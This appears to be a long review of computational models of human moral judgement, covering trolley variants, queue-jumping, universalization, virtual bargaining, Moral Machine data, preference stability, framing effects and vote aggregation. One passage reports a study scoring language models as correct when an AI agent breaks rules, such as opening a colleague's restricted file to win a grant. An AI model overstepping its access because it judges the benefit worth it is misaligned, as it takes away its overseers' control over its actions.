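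Suppose a household has ten kinds of event that a rule about mess might cover. In four of them the child makes the mess, and in six the child leaves someone else's. The narrow rule forbids only the first four, and the wide rule forbids all ten. If the violations that the child sees are a random sample of what the rule forbids, Bayes' rule gives:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × (1 / number of kinds of event it forbids)ⁿ

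Here n is the number of examples. If the child starts with no preference between the rules and sees one person scolded for making a mess, the probability of the narrow rule is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/10), or 0.71. After three such examples, it rises to 0.94. If the wide rule were true, it would be a coincidence that none of the three involved leaving a mess. If the child ever sees someone scolded for leaving a mess, the probability of the narrow rule falls to 0.

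The conclusion depends on the sampling assumption. If parents notice only the messes that children make, the examples would look the same under either rule, and the child should learn nothing about which rule is right.

In an experiment by Nichols and colleagues, participants inferred an act-based rule after a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. They were more confident than the calculation above would justify after one example, which could mean that people are born with a bias towards such rules. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest instead that people expect a new rule to be act-based because they have learned that most rules are. If that experience makes the starting probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, a single example raises it to 0.96.

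A rule against killing would explain why people object more to actions than to omissions, but not why they object more to killing as a means than to killing as a side effect. The man in blue causes a death in the switch, loop and footbridge cases, so the rule forbids his action equally in all three. The size principle could in theory support an even narrower rule against killing as a means if all the examples a child sees are deliberate, but the child would then have to recognise which harms were intended. A single scolding for an accidental injury, or for knocking over a glass while reaching for the biscuits, would also teach the child that rules can cover unintended harms.

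### A case that separates the accounts

One scenario with four versions could test these explanations against each other. A trolley is heading for five people, and a large person is standing on a trapdoor in a bridge over the track. In version 1, a heavy block also sits on the trapdoor. Pulling a light lever drops both onto the track, where the block stops the trolley and the person dies. Each later version changes one detail:

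- In version 2 there is no block, so the person's body has to stop the trolley.
- In version 3 the lever is stiff, and the agent needs all his strength to pull it.
- In version 4 there is no lever, and the agent uses the same strength to push the person off with his hands.

The table shows how each account predicts judgement will change from one version to the next. It uses the form of dual-process theory that includes personal force, and the action-value account includes Cushman's subgoals.

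| Account | Version 1 to 2: harm becomes a means | Version 2 to 3: more effort | Version 3 to 4: personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Harsher | No change | No change |
| Dual-process theory | No change | No change | Harsher |
| Action values | Harsher | No change | Harsher |
| Moral dynamics | No change | Harsher | No change |
| Act-based rule against killing | No change | No change | No change |

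Existing results suggest what would happen at two of these steps. The cases of Oscar and Ned resemble versions 1 and 2, and people judged Ned more harshly. Experiments on personal force resemble the step from 3 to 4, although pushing someone usually also takes more effort than using a switch. If both results held for these versions, only the action-value row would match them. But a model that computed intention and added a weight for personal force would make the same predictions.

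Cushman also predicts that people will judge pushing someone with the hands as worse than pushing them with the buttocks, even with the same contact and force, because only the first is a typical way to hurt people. Testing this could distinguish his account from the combined model, but in 2013 he left the test to future research.

Rushing the participants could also help. In *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) review evidence that people weigh mental states differently depending on time pressure and mental load. They propose that people consider intentions when benefits such as accuracy outweigh drawbacks such as mental effort. If so, rushed participants might distinguish less between versions 1 and 2. Dual-process theory predicts instead that rushing will make people object more to the push in version 4. But if that effect is as small as the pooled estimate of 0.06, an experiment would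 need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

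## How context changes the verdict on an action

A learned rule gives the same answer in every scenario it covers, as does a fixed set of moral weights wherever the same features appear. People are more flexible. Someone who objects to queue-jumping will usually let a customer who has dropped his spoon ask for a new one without waiting. A modeller could add an exception for this case, but people also make exceptions in situations they have never met.

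### Exceptions to a rule about queues

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied such exceptions with 25 scenarios about waiting in line. Twelve take place in a deli, seven in a line for a bathroom and six at airport security. In each, someone has a reason for going ahead of the others. The researchers analysed answers from 301 people, each of whom judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable in the scenarios for one of the three places.

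Some of the reasons for cutting in line differ only slightly. A customer eating lunch at the deli might want more tap water or want to buy another soda. Serving either could delay the line equally, but Awad and colleagues expected people to object more to cutting in line for the soda.

Participants also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off the queue-jumping would make the first, middle and last person in the line, everyone in the line combined, and the queue-jumper. They rated how things would go if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue, and how likely the situation was to arise. The researchers themselves recorded whether the queue-jumper wanted the line's main service, such as buying something at the deli.

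A flat ban on queue-jumping would predict low approval everywhere. A ban that applies only to people who want the main service would predict high approval in some scenarios and low approval in the rest, and it would make someone who is about to vomit wait for the toilet. The actual approval rates fitted neither rule, because they varied by degrees. People approved less when they thought the consequences were worse, and the rating of what would happen if everyone did the same had the strongest relationship with approval. (Awad and colleagues report these correlations as negative. On a scale where higher numbers mean better off, they should be positive, so one of the codings was presumably reversed.)

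To represent the results, the researchers extended the conditional preference network, a graph that records what someone prefers and what the preference depends on. For example, a person might prefer red wine to white if there is meat. Their version, the SEP-net, has three layers:

- scenario variables, such as the place and the reason for jumping the queue
- evaluation variables, such as the effect on the last person in line
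- a preference variable, which here is the verdict on whether jumping the queue is acceptable

The scenario can affect the verdict directly or through people's evaluations of it. Awad and colleagues liken the direct route to fast, rule-based thinking and the indirect route to slow deliberation. In their data, the reason for jumping the queue affected almost all the evaluations. Most of the evaluations were related to the verdict, but the benefit to the queue-jumper was not, which is surprising because one of the reasons was a diabetic's urgent need for sugar. Verdicts also differed between the airport and the other two places, but the study used different reasons in each place, so the reasons could have caused that difference.

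The SEP-net is more a way of organising the findings than a tested model of them. It ranks "acceptable" above or below "unacceptable" for each combination of variables, so it does not give the graded approval rates that the researchers set out to predict. The study also does not establish whether the evaluations produce the verdicts. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving any verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the consequences without being asked, but the same result would be expected if people reached their verdicts in some other way and rated the consequences to match.

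### What if everyone felt free to do it?

The rating most closely related to approval reflects a familiar way of arguing about right and wrong, which is to imagine that everyone felt free to do the same thing. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this universalization and propose that people sometimes use it to judge an action.

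The verdict on an action depends on how many people would do it if they felt free to. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but becoming a dentist is not wrong. Most people don't want to be dentists, so letting everyone choose does no harm.

Universalization is easiest to test in what Levine and colleagues call threshold problems, where an action is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In their main scenario, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a new hook that catches far more fish comes on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population will collapse if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook. In one version, none of the others are interested in it. In the other, they would all like to catch more fish but have decided against the hook because they worry the fish will run out. John knows in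 both versions that nobody else will use the hook, so he will harm no one by using it.

The model compares the total utility if nobody acts, U(0), with the total if all n interested people act:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

The number τ sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the verdict, and β represents a general tendency to approve or disapprove. Suppose the total utility is 0 if nobody uses the hook, 1 if only John does and −1 if all 20 do. With τ at 1 and β at 0, the probability of approval is 0.73 when only John is interested and 0.27 when all 20 are. A model of actual outcomes would give 0.73 in both cases, because John is the only person who will use the hook.

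Among 608 participants, 76% approved when nobody else was interested and 44% when everyone was. These figures combine the fishing story with four others, about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

Participants might have been relying on the other holidaymakers' example instead of imagining a collapse. If 19 people want to use a hook but choose not to, they may seem to be following a norm. In the next experiment, the others were again all interested in the hook but refused to use it because they were committed to traditional fishing. When the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook, 51% of participants approved of John's plan. When any number of people could use it safely, 93% approved. The other holidaymakers behaved the same way in both versions, so their example alone cannot explain the difference.

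In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that will kill the fish if too many people use it. His business does not depend on the fish, but approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen also wanted to use the oil. So participants were considering the fishermen's interests, not only whether letting everyone use the oil would defeat John's own purpose.

Only a minority of people seem to reason this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people for each participant, 55% always approved, 18% never did, and 27% changed their verdicts, mostly when the number passed the harm threshold. If all of that 27% approved below the threshold and disapproved above it, overall approval would fall from 82% to 55%. A smooth curve could fit those averages even if it matched almost no individual's judgements. Some participants may also have kept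 the same answer to appear consistent, so 27% could be an underestimate.

Universalization is most useful for explaining why people object to actions that do no harm by themselves, such as not voting. People can object to armed robbery without imagining everyone becoming a robber, because a single robbery does harm. Levine and colleagues do not claim that universalization is the main way people make moral judgements.

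### What the people affected would agree to

Universalization usually makes people stricter than they would be if they considered only actual outcomes, but another procedure can make them more lenient than a rule would. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) suggest that people sometimes decide whether to break a rule by imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could discuss it. They call this virtual bargaining, and it is a psychological counterpart of contractualism, the family of moral theories that base permissibility on agreement. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research in this area, also compares universalization to working out what everyone could agree to.

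The scenarios are deliberately strange, so that people cannot rely on verdicts from familiar situations. A wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue or spilling bleach on the lawn. Doing this would normally violate the neighbour's property rights. But if the stranger offers a million dollars to have the neighbour's mailbox painted, the neighbour might be delighted to share the money and repaint the mailbox afterwards.

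In the first experiment, 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing a house. Each person saw one offer, between $100 and $1 million, except in one group, where the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son if he refused. Another 100 people estimated how much money the owner would want for allowing each kind of damage.

Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the compensation people thought an owner would want. Both effects were statistically significant. A rule that never allows damage to someone else's property predicts neither effect, and a rule that treats serious damage as worse predicts only the second. However, 59.7% of participants rejected every offer they saw, as the strict rule predicts. Approval rarely passed 50% except when Hank's son was in danger.

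Approval alone cannot show that people were imagining a bargain. People would also prefer larger offers and less damage if they wanted only to maximise the total benefit, or if they thought Hank should care a little about his neighbour. Levine and colleagues therefore also asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour after accepting.

Suppose Hank is offered a million dollars to do something that would cause his neighbour damage costing 10,000 dollars to repair. If only the total matters, Hank can keep all the money. If an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more, an almost even split is best, however small the damage. If Hank has some concern for his neighbour but puts himself first, he should pay roughly the cost of repairs. In an imagined negotiation, the neighbour might reasonably settle for the cost of repairs or refuse the deal unless he gets half, so virtual bargaining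 predicts that some people will suggest about 10,000 dollars and others about half a million.

Levine and colleagues conclude from their series of experiments that people sometimes use virtual bargaining, and that it explains the data better than rules and outcomes do. They acknowledge that the payments predicted in the first experiment could also come from a mixture of concern for the neighbour and a wish to maximise the total benefit, and they examine this possibility in a later experiment.

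Hank's plan always uses damage as a means, since the stranger will pay only if Hank does the damage. The experiments therefore suggest that some people accept harm as a means if the victim would have agreed to it. This resembles the Kantian objection to using someone without consent, except that the consent is imagined rather than real.

Virtual bargaining does not explain why people object more to harm as a means in trolley cases. If the people involved bargained knowing their positions, the person who would be sacrificed would refuse in both the switch and footbridge cases. If the six potential victims had to agree before knowing their positions, as in the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", each would have a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man in blue acted and a one-in-six chance otherwise. They would therefore favour acting in the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Neither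 kind of bargain distinguishes the three cases, so a model would still need something like the removal test to identify the means.

### Choosing a procedure by its costs

Imagining a negotiation takes more effort than following a rule. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should choose between such procedures by weighing the likely benefit of a better answer against the effort of finding it. The proposal adapts a theory of human moral thinking in which rules are low-effort approximations of the agreements people would reach with unlimited time and information.

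They measure the quality of an arrangement x by its Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining:

mutual benefit of x = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement. In Hank's case, suppose he receives a million dollars and pays his neighbour y dollars for 10,000 dollars of damage. If utility is proportional to money, Hank gains 1,000,000 − y and the neighbour gains y − 10,000. These gains add up to 990,000 whatever y is, so a model that maximises the total scores every payment equally. The product of the gains is highest when both people gain the same amount, which happens when Hank pays 505,000 dollars. The product is zero if either person gains nothing.

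The system then chooses the procedure m with the highest expected net benefit:

choose m to maximise E[Δu₁(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

Here x_m is the arrangement that procedure m leads to, C measures the resources the procedure uses, and E is the average over the system's uncertainty about people's utilities. Suppose that in a strange situation, following a rule has an expected Nash product of 5 and a C of 1, while simulating a negotiation has an expected product of 30 and a C of 10. The net benefits are 4 and 20, so the system should simulate the negotiation. In a routine situation where both procedures lead to a product of 5, the net benefits are 4 and −5, so the system should follow the rule.

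In this formula, two losses of 10 have the same product as two gains of 10, so the modeller has to exclude arrangements that leave people worse off. The cost term also has to be on the same scale as the product of utilities, which changes with the number of people. Before using a procedure, a system can only estimate how good the answer would be.

Levine and colleagues avoid these difficulties by giving language models written instructions instead of calculating the formula. They tested four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) with four kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a yes-or-no answer, the second told the model to apply simple rules, and the third told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to choose between rules and negotiation by considering how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake.

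The researchers developed the prompts on 130 cases like Hank's. They then used 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a rule, half of them "easy" and half "hard". In a hard case, breaking the rule does minor harm and benefits everyone. For example, an AI research assistant could open a colleague's restricted file to help the research group win a million-dollar grant. In an easy case, breaking the rule does more harm and slightly benefits one person.

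| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Length of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Very short |
| Apply rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose a procedure | Nearly perfect | High | In between |

The models that chose a procedure tended to use rules in the easy cases and negotiation in the hard ones. The prompt improved the results most for o4-mini, the smallest model.

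These results show that the models could follow the instructions, but they are weak evidence about moral judgement. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, using the same standard of mutual benefit that the negotiation prompt described. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy case, so a model could have got full marks just by comparing the sizes of the benefit and the harm. In the development cases, the correct answer was always to accept a huge offer in return for minor damage, but most participants in the earlier experiment on people had rejected every offer they saw.

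*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on this theory of human thinking, argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which procedure people use. It notes that people prefer some kinds of judgement to others and that they keep making model-free decisions, which rely on stored values like those in Cushman's account of pushing. Someone with plenty of time to imagine a negotiation may still think that a rule against using other people's property should not be negotiable.

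### How many people and how many steps

A moral problem can also be hard because it involves many people or because its consequences take a long time to appear. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) call these two sources of difficulty breadth and depth. They represent a situation as a graph, with a node for each person or group and a link wherever one affects another. Breadth, b, is the number of nodes plus the number of links. Depth, H, is the number of steps of consequences the decision-maker follows.

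Their simplified formula for the cost of thinking is:

cost = α × b + β × b × H^p

The first term is the effort of representing everyone, and the second is the effort of following the consequences. α and β scale the two terms, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the second grows with depth. Suppose all three constants are 1 and the decision-maker has 110 units of effort available. They can follow nine steps with a breadth of 11, but only four with a breadth of 22.

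Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two pairs. A moderator wants to reduce polarisation and can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions have an immediate benefit but create resentment. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction only the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
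|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three people, the two extremists and the connector, because this quickly stops extreme views from spreading. Over a longer period, the connector's resentment reaches both sides, so sanctioning only the extremists works better. The wrong choice results in a loss of about 0.32, which Kanwal and colleagues call regret. A moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as a single group makes the same mistake however far ahead they look, because they cannot sanction the extremists separately.

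Two people with the same values could therefore reach different verdicts because they consider different numbers of people or look different distances ahead. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this theoretical framework with a worked example, but they did not test experimentally whether people think this way. They also assume that the decision-maker already knows what is valuable and how events affect one another.

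Greater breadth and depth would not explain all the exceptions and objections in the earlier experiments. Someone who considered everyone at the lake and followed every consequence would still find that John's hook harms nobody, since no one else will use one. Many participants objected anyway, apparently because of what would happen in an imaginary situation. In Bounded Morality, the ideal verdict depends on actual consequences, so their objection would count as a mistake unless the framework's measure of value were changed.

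### Deciding which facts matter

All of these methods begin with a description of the situation, and the choice of which facts to include can determine the verdict. Awad and colleagues admit that the "main service" of a line is open to interpretation. The deli customer who needs a spoon wants the main service if the line is for getting anything from the cashier, but not if it is for buying things.

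Universalization has a similar problem. The rules "use the new hook if you want to" and "use the new hook if you know that nobody else will" both permit what John plans to do, but the fish population would collapse only if everyone felt free to follow the first. Virtual bargaining requires someone to decide who takes part in the imagined negotiation. For example, one of Hank's possible tasks is to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter, and the deal might look worse if she had a say. Models that let people's confidence in different ethical theories vary with context face the same objection, because someone has to decide which contexts are alike.

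The best available reply is that these procedures at least provide a test of relevance, since a fact matters if changing it would change the result. Whether the customer wants a spoon or a sandwich matters because it affects how long people wait, while the colour of his coat doesn't and can be left out. A fixed table of features provides no such test. If rules approximate agreements, their purpose also suggests where to look for exceptions. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, that agreement matters because the ban exists to protect them.

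Nor does a person have to investigate every fact. In resource-rational contractualism, looking for information has a cost like any other kind of thinking, and it is worth doing when the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost. Suppose the stranger offers Hank 1,000 dollars to paint the mailbox. There is a 90% chance that the neighbour would want only 50 dollars to repaint it, and a 10% chance that his grandfather made it and he would want 20,000 dollars. If we judge the deal by its total benefit, the expected value of accepting without checking is:

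0.9 × 950 − 0.1 × 19,000 = −1,045

Hank should therefore refuse. If he could first find out who made the mailbox, he would accept only when it was ordinary, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 950 = 855 dollars. He should be willing to spend up to that amount to find out.

The reply only partly succeeds. Hank can calculate the value of asking about the mailbox because he has already thought that it might be a family heirloom. If that had never occurred to him, the situation would have seemed ordinary and the calculation would have given him no reason to ask. The formulas can compare facts once someone has proposed them, but they do not explain how people think of the right facts so quickly.

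## Differences between people, societies and occasions

Two people can consider the same facts and reach different verdicts, and one person can answer the same question differently on different days. No single set of moral weights can predict all of these answers. Anyone who wants a machine to follow people's values must also decide whose answers to use, and which of a person's answers to use when they vary from day to day.

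### Clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared Moral Machine answers from the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They described each country by nine numbers, such as the strength of its preference for saving the young over the old, and standardised them to show how far the country was from the average. They then grouped the countries using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every country in its own group and keeps merging the two groups whose combination adds least to the variation within groups.

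The countries fell into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence.

Preferences for saving younger people and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and a strong preference for saving women and fit people. All three clusters had about the same slight preference for pedestrians over passengers and the same moderate preference for people crossing legally. The clusters also appeared among respondents who had seen only the pictures, so translation of the written descriptions is unlikely to explain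 them.

Standardising the numbers can make small differences look large. If every country's preference on some factor lay between 0.05 and 0.07, a country at 0.07 would still count as extreme. The clusters mostly differ in the strength of their preferences, not their direction. Similarly, the 42-country trolley study found that people in every country ranked the scenarios in the same order of approval, but the levels of approval differed.

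The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). People in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger group, and people in collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for saving the young. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see rules broken more often. These correlations are between countries, so they do not show that an individualistic person in Japan will answer like an American.

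### Individuals within a group

Almost half a million respondents also gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. None of these six traits changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, on the scale where the overall preference for saving the young was 0.49. No trait divided people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both favoured saving women, though women did so more strongly.

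People might still differ a lot in ways that these traits do not predict, and measuring this requires many answers from each person. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Volunteers judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, who each gave at least 300 answers.

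Boerstler and colleagues trained statistical models on these answers, used each model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, and counted how often two models agreed. For comparison, they did the same with simulated people who always followed a fixed list of rules.

| Models compared | Agreement in study 1 | Agreement in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
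| One person in two different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| One simulated rule-follower in two different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The simulated people do not reach 100% because 60 choices are too few to determine a rule exactly. Real people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with others. But the true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. Models trained on one session each would have contained more error and agreed less.

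Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between real and simulated people as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Randomness in people's choices may be a simpler explanation. The simulated choices contain none, whereas a person with constant weights who chooses by the sigmoid rule will give slightly different answers each time. That alone would make the models from two sessions differ more.

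### The same person on another day

Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. The second study also had three controversial pairs, and people departed from their own usual choice on these 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

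Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, and when a window asked them to confirm a choice, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They were less consistent when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores, as the sigmoid rule predicts.

Repeating the questions also helps separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. Answers to one of the controversial pairs split 53% to 47%. If everyone had been almost undecided, a person who judged the pair 20 times would have made their more frequent choice about 59% of the time on average, but the actual average was 86%. If everyone were that consistent, the split would mean that about 54% of people leaned towards one patient and 46% towards the other. Most of the variation on this pair therefore came from disagreement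 between people.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found more direct signs of change in 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of kidney choices. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person's sessions also agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Constant randomness would not produce this pattern, so some people's weights probably changed, though the correlation is weak.

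A neural network trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for the most stable people. In three of four tests, its errors for the unstable group also increased as those people answered more questions after the training session.

Many of the people with stable answers gradually relied on fewer features. They might have been getting tired, or working out what mattered to them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study from the same research group, has examples of the second. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

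When a person's answer changes between sessions, the reason for the change affects which answer a model should learn from. If the person has reflected and changed their mind, the later answer is the better guide to their values, but if they are tired, the earlier one is. A model that fits a single set of weights to all the sessions mixes the two kinds of change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot settle this from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

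### The same choice in different words

People's answers can also change with the wording. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option and only 22% of the second did.

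A valence framing effect occurs when people respond differently to a description of lives saved than to an equivalent description of lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people judged the two versions, the standardised difference was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who sees one wording favours the certain option more than 69% of those who see the other.

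The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. A standard correction added 93 hypothetical missing results and reduced the estimate to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28), which lowers the 69% to 59%. The effect was slightly larger in the original disease problem than in other scenarios, but it also appeared in scenarios that were not about life and death.

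Neither a model of outcomes nor one that also identifies means can predict this effect of wording, because the two versions describe the same outcomes and the same plans. A model meant only to predict people's answers should therefore take the wording as an input, but one meant to capture their values probably should not let the wording affect its output, since hardly anyone thinks that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" are morally different.

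McDonald and colleagues use the same point to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements need no support from further reasoning. If people accept an option under one description and reject it under an equivalent one, at least one of the judgements must be wrong. A process that often produces such conflicts is not reliable enough to justify judgements by itself. Some intuitionists reply that supposedly equivalent wordings convey different information. For instance, readers might take "200 people will be saved" to imply that something could still be done for the other 400.

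The average effect does not show how many people the wording influences. In the disease problem, the difference of 50 percentage points means that at least half of people would switch between the certain option and the gamble. But up to 94% could switch, if 72% switched in one direction and 22% in the other. Only experiments that show both versions to the same people can narrow this range, and most of the experiments did not do that.

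### Inferring a shared rule

Some differences between societies come from rules that people follow without particularly wanting to. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray across the room could conclude that the diner likes returning trays, or that people there are expected to. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models how people decide whether such behavior reflects one person's desire or a norm that affects everyone in the same setting.

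Suppose the visitor thinks there is a 50% chance of a norm. One in five people like returning trays and always do so. The others return them only if there is a norm, and even then only three-quarters of them comply. A random diner therefore returns the tray with a probability of 0.8 if the norm exists and 0.2 if it does not. After one diner returns a tray:

P(norm | tray returned) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

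If three different diners return their trays, the probability rises to 0.98. If one diner returns a tray on three different days, it stays at 0.80, because the first return already showed what that diner does, assuming that each person always behaves the same way.

The other diners' behaviour also changes what the visitor should think about the first diner. After the first diner returns a tray, there is a 40% chance that this diner likes returning trays. This falls to 26% once two more people have returned theirs, because a norm has become a better explanation.

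Enforcement is also evidence of a norm. If the first diner had left the tray on the table, the probability of a norm would have dropped to 0.20. If a stranger had then asked the diner to take it back, the probability would have risen to 0.71, assuming such requests are ten times as common where there is a norm.

Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model, which averages people's moral weights, would instead explain the returned trays by giving each diner, and therefore the group norm, a positive weight on returning them. The two approaches could fit the same observations but make different predictions. If diners had only been following a norm, most would stop returning their trays once the cafeteria put up a sign asking people to leave them on the tables. If they valued returning trays for its own sake, they would still have a reason to do it.

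The 2019 paper tested its models on 200 Americans, using a story about returning trays and another about littering. Some participants estimated how likely various desires and actions were with and without a norm, and the researchers used these estimates to calibrate the models. Other participants judged how likely the norm was after seeing someone follow it, break it or enforce it. The models predicted these judgements well, and much better than versions that left out either norms or desires.

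The paper also compared three models, in which norms affect actions by changing desires, without changing desires, or in both ways. Participants' direct estimates supported the third model. It also gave the best predictions for littering, but the two simpler models did better for the trays.

Both norms were familiar, and before seeing anyone act, many participants were already sure that the norms existed. The experiment therefore tested how people revise a belief about a known norm more than how they discover a new one. The model also starts with a particular norm to consider, whereas a visitor who had never thought of returning trays as a possible obligation to others would first have to come up with the idea.

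### Letting people vote

A machine that acts on behalf of many people needs a way to combine their values when they disagree. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose learning a model of society's preferences in advance and using it to simulate a vote whenever a dilemma arises. They built such a system for self-driving cars with data from 1.3 million Moral Machine users.

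Their algorithm relies on a property of voting rules called swap-dominance efficiency. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. When that is so, an efficient rule picks B only if it also picks A. With only two options, this amounts to following the majority.

One objection to voting is that a permanent minority would always lose. Suppose 60% of people want cars to protect passengers and 40% want them to protect pedestrians. If the machine holds a new vote for each accident, the majority will win every vote rather than 60% of them. Boerstler and colleagues cite Feffer and others, who warn that combining moral preferences can dilute minority opinions in a diverse population.

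Averaging the strength of people's preferences can protect a minority that cares more. If each of the 60% favours the passengers by 1 unit of utility and each of the 40% favours the pedestrians by 2, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which favours the pedestrians. But this method requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and it gives people with extreme views more influence.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that voting moves the moral problem elsewhere without removing it, because deciding who gets a say, how to measure their preferences and which procedure to use are themselves moral choices. These choices could matter a lot with the Moral Machine data, where samples from the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents. Giving each respondent one vote would give the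 country with the largest sample over 4,000 times as much influence as the one with the smallest, whereas giving each country one vote would give a respondent in the smallest sample over 4,000 times as much influence as one in the largest.

A vote can also produce a result that a society has ruled out. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving said that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, but Moral Machine respondents strongly preferred to save the young. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but they warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

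### Adjusting support for theories to the context

A machine could combine the ethical theories that people support instead of combining their preferences directly. A moral credence is the degree of confidence, or share of support, given to a theory. If 60% of a population favours judging actions by their consequences and 40% by rules, the theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The usual method scores each action under each theory, multiplies the scores by the credences, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

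Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that these credences should depend on the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a supply of scarce insulin in another. The country is under blockade, and whether the insulin is worth more than the patient depends on how long the blockade will last. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict that well. Szabo and Modgil therefore think it should give consequentialism less weight when it evaluates the room with the insulin, even if most people prefer that theory in general.

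They also suggest reducing credence because long-term consequences may be unpredictable, or because a rule may not have been written for a new kind of situation. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park may not have been written for a case where someone there needs an ambulance. A third reason is that an unexpected alternative may turn what seemed to be a duty into a sacrifice that nobody is obliged to make.

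Each reason is represented by a number g between 0 and 1, with lower numbers for less suitable theories. The adjusted credence in theory t when evaluating action x is:

c(t, x) = c(t) × g(t, x) / the sum of c × g over all theories

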